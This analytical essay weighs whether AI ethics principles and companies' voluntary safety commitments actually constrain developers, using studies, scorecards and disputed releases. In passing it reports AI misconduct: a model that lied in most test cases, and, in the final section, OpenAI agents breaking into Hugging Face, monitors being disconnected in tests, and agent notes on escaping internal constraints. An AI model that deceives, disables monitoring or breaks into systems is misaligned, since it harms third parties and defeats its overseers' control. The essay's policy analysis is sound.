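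Munn also thinks the principles do harm. They use up money and effort that could go to better causes, and they help companies delay regulation by making it look as though somebody is already dealing with the problem. He would rather see work on wider systems of oppression, and on narrower issues such as accuracy and auditing.

Munn's complaint that principles are vague is partly a complaint that they are not rules. "Fairness" has to stay general because reasonable measures of it conflict and the right choice depends on the use. A guideline can still require developers to choose a measure, explain the choice and publish the results. Similarly, the lack of penalties is a reason to add some. The auditing Munn prefers has the same problem, because an auditor needs a standard and somebody has to decide what that standard should protect.

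The claim that principles delay regulation is harder to assess, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. In Europe, principles do not seem to have prevented a law. The EU's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's recitals refer to the guidelines' seven principles. The United States fits Munn's account better. Companies made their promises to the White House in 2023 as a stopgap until regulation arrived, but the binding rules for the largest developers have come from states such as California.

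### An experiment with a code of ethics

Munn supports his case with an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is one of the largest professional bodies in computing, and it describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

The experiment involved 63 American software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Everyone imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. A control group of 34 students and 56 professionals learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals learned that the ACM code was the backbone, read a short version and received a link to the full text. Each person then considered 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas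 that programmers had described online. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced the cars' pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not have it.

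This is weaker evidence than Munn suggests. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of ten percentage points. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. Participants read for a few minutes and then said what they would do, which is quite unlike working for years under a code that managers enforce. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

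A known scandal may have more influence than a code of ethics. After the experiment, 19 students mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This does not prove that the story changed anyone's mind, because students who follow the news may simply be more conscientious. Still, it would make sense if it had, because the story includes the consequences of cheating, which had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by then.

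### How a principle can work through other people

Principles can affect developers by shaping later rules, even if the engineers they address never read them. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. California then made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to have one. Lawmakers would have found it much harder to require such a document if no company had written one, and companies that had already promised to write one could not easily argue that it was impossible.

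Published standards also help critics. A critic who thinks a company released a model recklessly can easily be dismissed as a pessimist. But if the company had promised not to release any model that failed a particular test, and this one failed it, the critic can point to the result. Because critics can use promises this way, companies also have a reason to promise less.

### Scores for the White House promises

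Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the mean was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing. (The conference version also gives 54% and 22.9% for these means, but the lower figures fit the scores it lists for each company.)

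These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be more or less than what they did. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security by describing their precautions, so security concerns don't fully excuse silence. They are an even weaker excuse for silence about rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where half the companies scored zero. Such rewards are useless if nobody knows about them, so those companies probably had little to offer.

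Companies could also earn points too easily. The mean score for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92%, but half the companies made no such models and so had nothing to label. Meta's work with two child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the promise was too vague to support a stricter test.

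The companies' motives are easier to see in the results for individual indicators than in the totals. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. None earned the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Commercial interest explains much of this difference, which cannot be due to the promises themselves because the companies had made them all in the same document.

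The scores also don't show whether the companies changed, because nobody scored them before they signed, and a company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

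### Grading the safety frameworks

The Seoul promises were easier to check, at least at first, because each company had to publish a framework by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve published frameworks. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published none. They clearly broke their promise, but this attracted far less attention than the arguments over what the published frameworks mean.

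The researchers, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

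A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are not just a result of impossible demands. But the criteria are deliberately strict, and a young industry was bound to do badly on them. The study assesses only what companies wrote, which they may not follow in practice. It checks whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process is any good. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

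The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including test results, lawsuits, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the 37 indicators. Anthropic again came first, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

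The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still run its business carefully. The index also uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for one of its six subjects, so its support for Stelling and colleagues' findings is not fully independent.

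| Company | White House promises | Safety framework | Future of Life Institute (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
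| Mistral | did not sign | none published | 0.33 |

The rankings broadly agree, but OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% show how much a score depends on what is being measured. To earn a point in the first column, a company needed public evidence that it had done something roughly like what it promised. The second column measures whether a company's rules are as exact as those of a mature, dangerous industry. None of the columns reveals much about justice or user education, because the institute has no indicator devoted to either, although one of the benchmarks it uses partly covers fairness.

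### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares AI companies' conduct with their published safety policies. Gallagher sets out the group's main allegations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In the simplest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This is a poor excuse if the framework made no such exception, and programmers have good reason to care whether an assistant lies about what it has done to their files. The promise evidently did not determine xAI's decision, and SB 53 was not yet in force. xAI most likely released the model because it wanted to sell a coding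 model.

Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro from the start.

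The jump in the score does not prove this, since a model can do much better on such tests when it has more time to reason. If Google did carry out further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders could not tell because they had only the spokesperson's statement. Competition gave Google a reason to release quickly, though there is no direct evidence of why it acted as it did.

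The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise that had acquired legal force. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI should therefore have added special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that it broke SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously over long periods.

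OpenAI also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. The concession makes deliberate deception less likely, but it does not help the framework's credibility, because a rule meant to constrain a release should be clear before the release. According to Gallagher, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, the safeguards depended on a condition that the company could not reliably test for.

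The law seems to have affected the argument over the release more than the release itself. OpenAI had to explain how it interpreted particular words, because a breach could now bring a penalty. That explanation is useful, but a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford the fine, and no independent body had to settle the disagreement before customers received the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

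Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the best-known example of a promise that could require sacrifice from a developer. It committed the company to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. In February 2026 the third version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what remains as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do.

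Anthropic staff have explained why. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had given in by making unreasonable judgements.

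Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if a test result can halt a company's main business, everybody involved in the test has a reason to hope for a particular answer. A policy with milder consequences might produce more honest measurements, which would help governments and rivals as well as the company. A pause by one developer might also achieve little if the others carried on. But milder consequences also make the test result matter less, and having outsiders make the measurements is another way to keep them honest.

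The old promise was also weaker than its reputation because it already had an exception, which the third version widened while also removing a rule. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from the previous version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was already creating similar risks. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

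Commercial pressure is the main explanation for the change, as the company largely acknowledges. Publicity did not prevent it, although Anthropic had more to lose than most from looking unreliable. SB 53 did not prevent it either. Shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers this document much thinner than the scaling policy, and Stelling and colleagues also found it less comprehensive. If the law covers only the thinner document, Anthropic can change its more demanding promises without breaking the law. SB 53 was always likely to create this incentive to promise little.

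The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the later one no longer named the three councils responsible for oversight, and let the company consider how much risk a model added beyond that of models competitors had already released. xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 draft, but not in its August version. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified these changes. Anthropic published long explanations of its own changes, which did not restore its promises but gave critics reasoning to respond to.

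During the same period, five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States. This is some of the better evidence that law changes what developers do. The change is limited, perhaps because the laws require a framework but mostly let the company decide how strict it should be, so a developer can publish a fuller framework while promising less.

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the AI companies should write the standards. In the United States, a private board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to, and AI could have a similar arrangement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, regards the flexibility of SB 53 as a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. An expert board would partly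 meet his objection, but it would still have to keep up with the technology and find experts who do not depend on the companies.

### When developers held back

Anthropic has kept at least one expensive promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. No law required the refusal, and the company had an immediate commercial interest in agreeing. Its stated limits therefore seem to be the best explanation for the decision, though a reputation for having limits is also valuable to a company that recruits researchers who care about them.

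The same company kept this promise but dropped the one about pausing. It may have done so because a developer that refuses one customer loses only a contract, while one that pauses alone could lose its place among the leading developers.

Even the promise that Anthropic kept is hard to check. When an interviewer asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used. He also maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A limit on use is much less effective if the company that set it cannot see how its customer is using the system.

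OpenAI is the most prominent recent example of a developer holding back a model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out tighter rules under which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says these requirements are slowing its releases. This is the company's own account, but it describes changes in conduct, which most of the studies above could not measure.

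A promise may have contributed, since OpenAI had published a safety framework. But the Seoul promise not to deploy a model applies to severe risks above a stated threshold, and a bad result in an internal test does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed such a threshold. A company's internal standard can be stricter than its public promise, but the company can relax that standard without telling anyone.

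The timing suggests that publicity and the law had more influence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company on 4 August that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Their letter quotes reports of earlier warning signs, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. If those reports are accurate, the company already had reasons for caution before July, but by September it also faced a public scandal and the threat of prosecution.

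Commercial interest is harder to separate from the other influences. Shelving the model meant losing sales, but few businesses want a model that did badly in its maker's own safety tests, and another break-in could have cost far more than a late release. OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules for everyone. In August, Fortune reported that the company was calling for a stronger SB 53, after lobbying against the law the year before. One expert suggested that tougher requirements could hold back OpenAI's competitors, and that calling for them could help reassure regulators and investors after the break-in. Even if those were OpenAI's motives, they would not make the proposal a bad one.

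OpenAI probably shelved the model because of both the tests and the scandal. It knew the model was a problem only because of the tests, and it might have been more willing to release the model anyway if there had been no scandal. A company that shelves one model may still treat the next one differently. A later model can pass the company's safety tests because the model has improved or because the company has relaxed its standard, and outsiders would need to see both models' results on the same tests to know which had happened.
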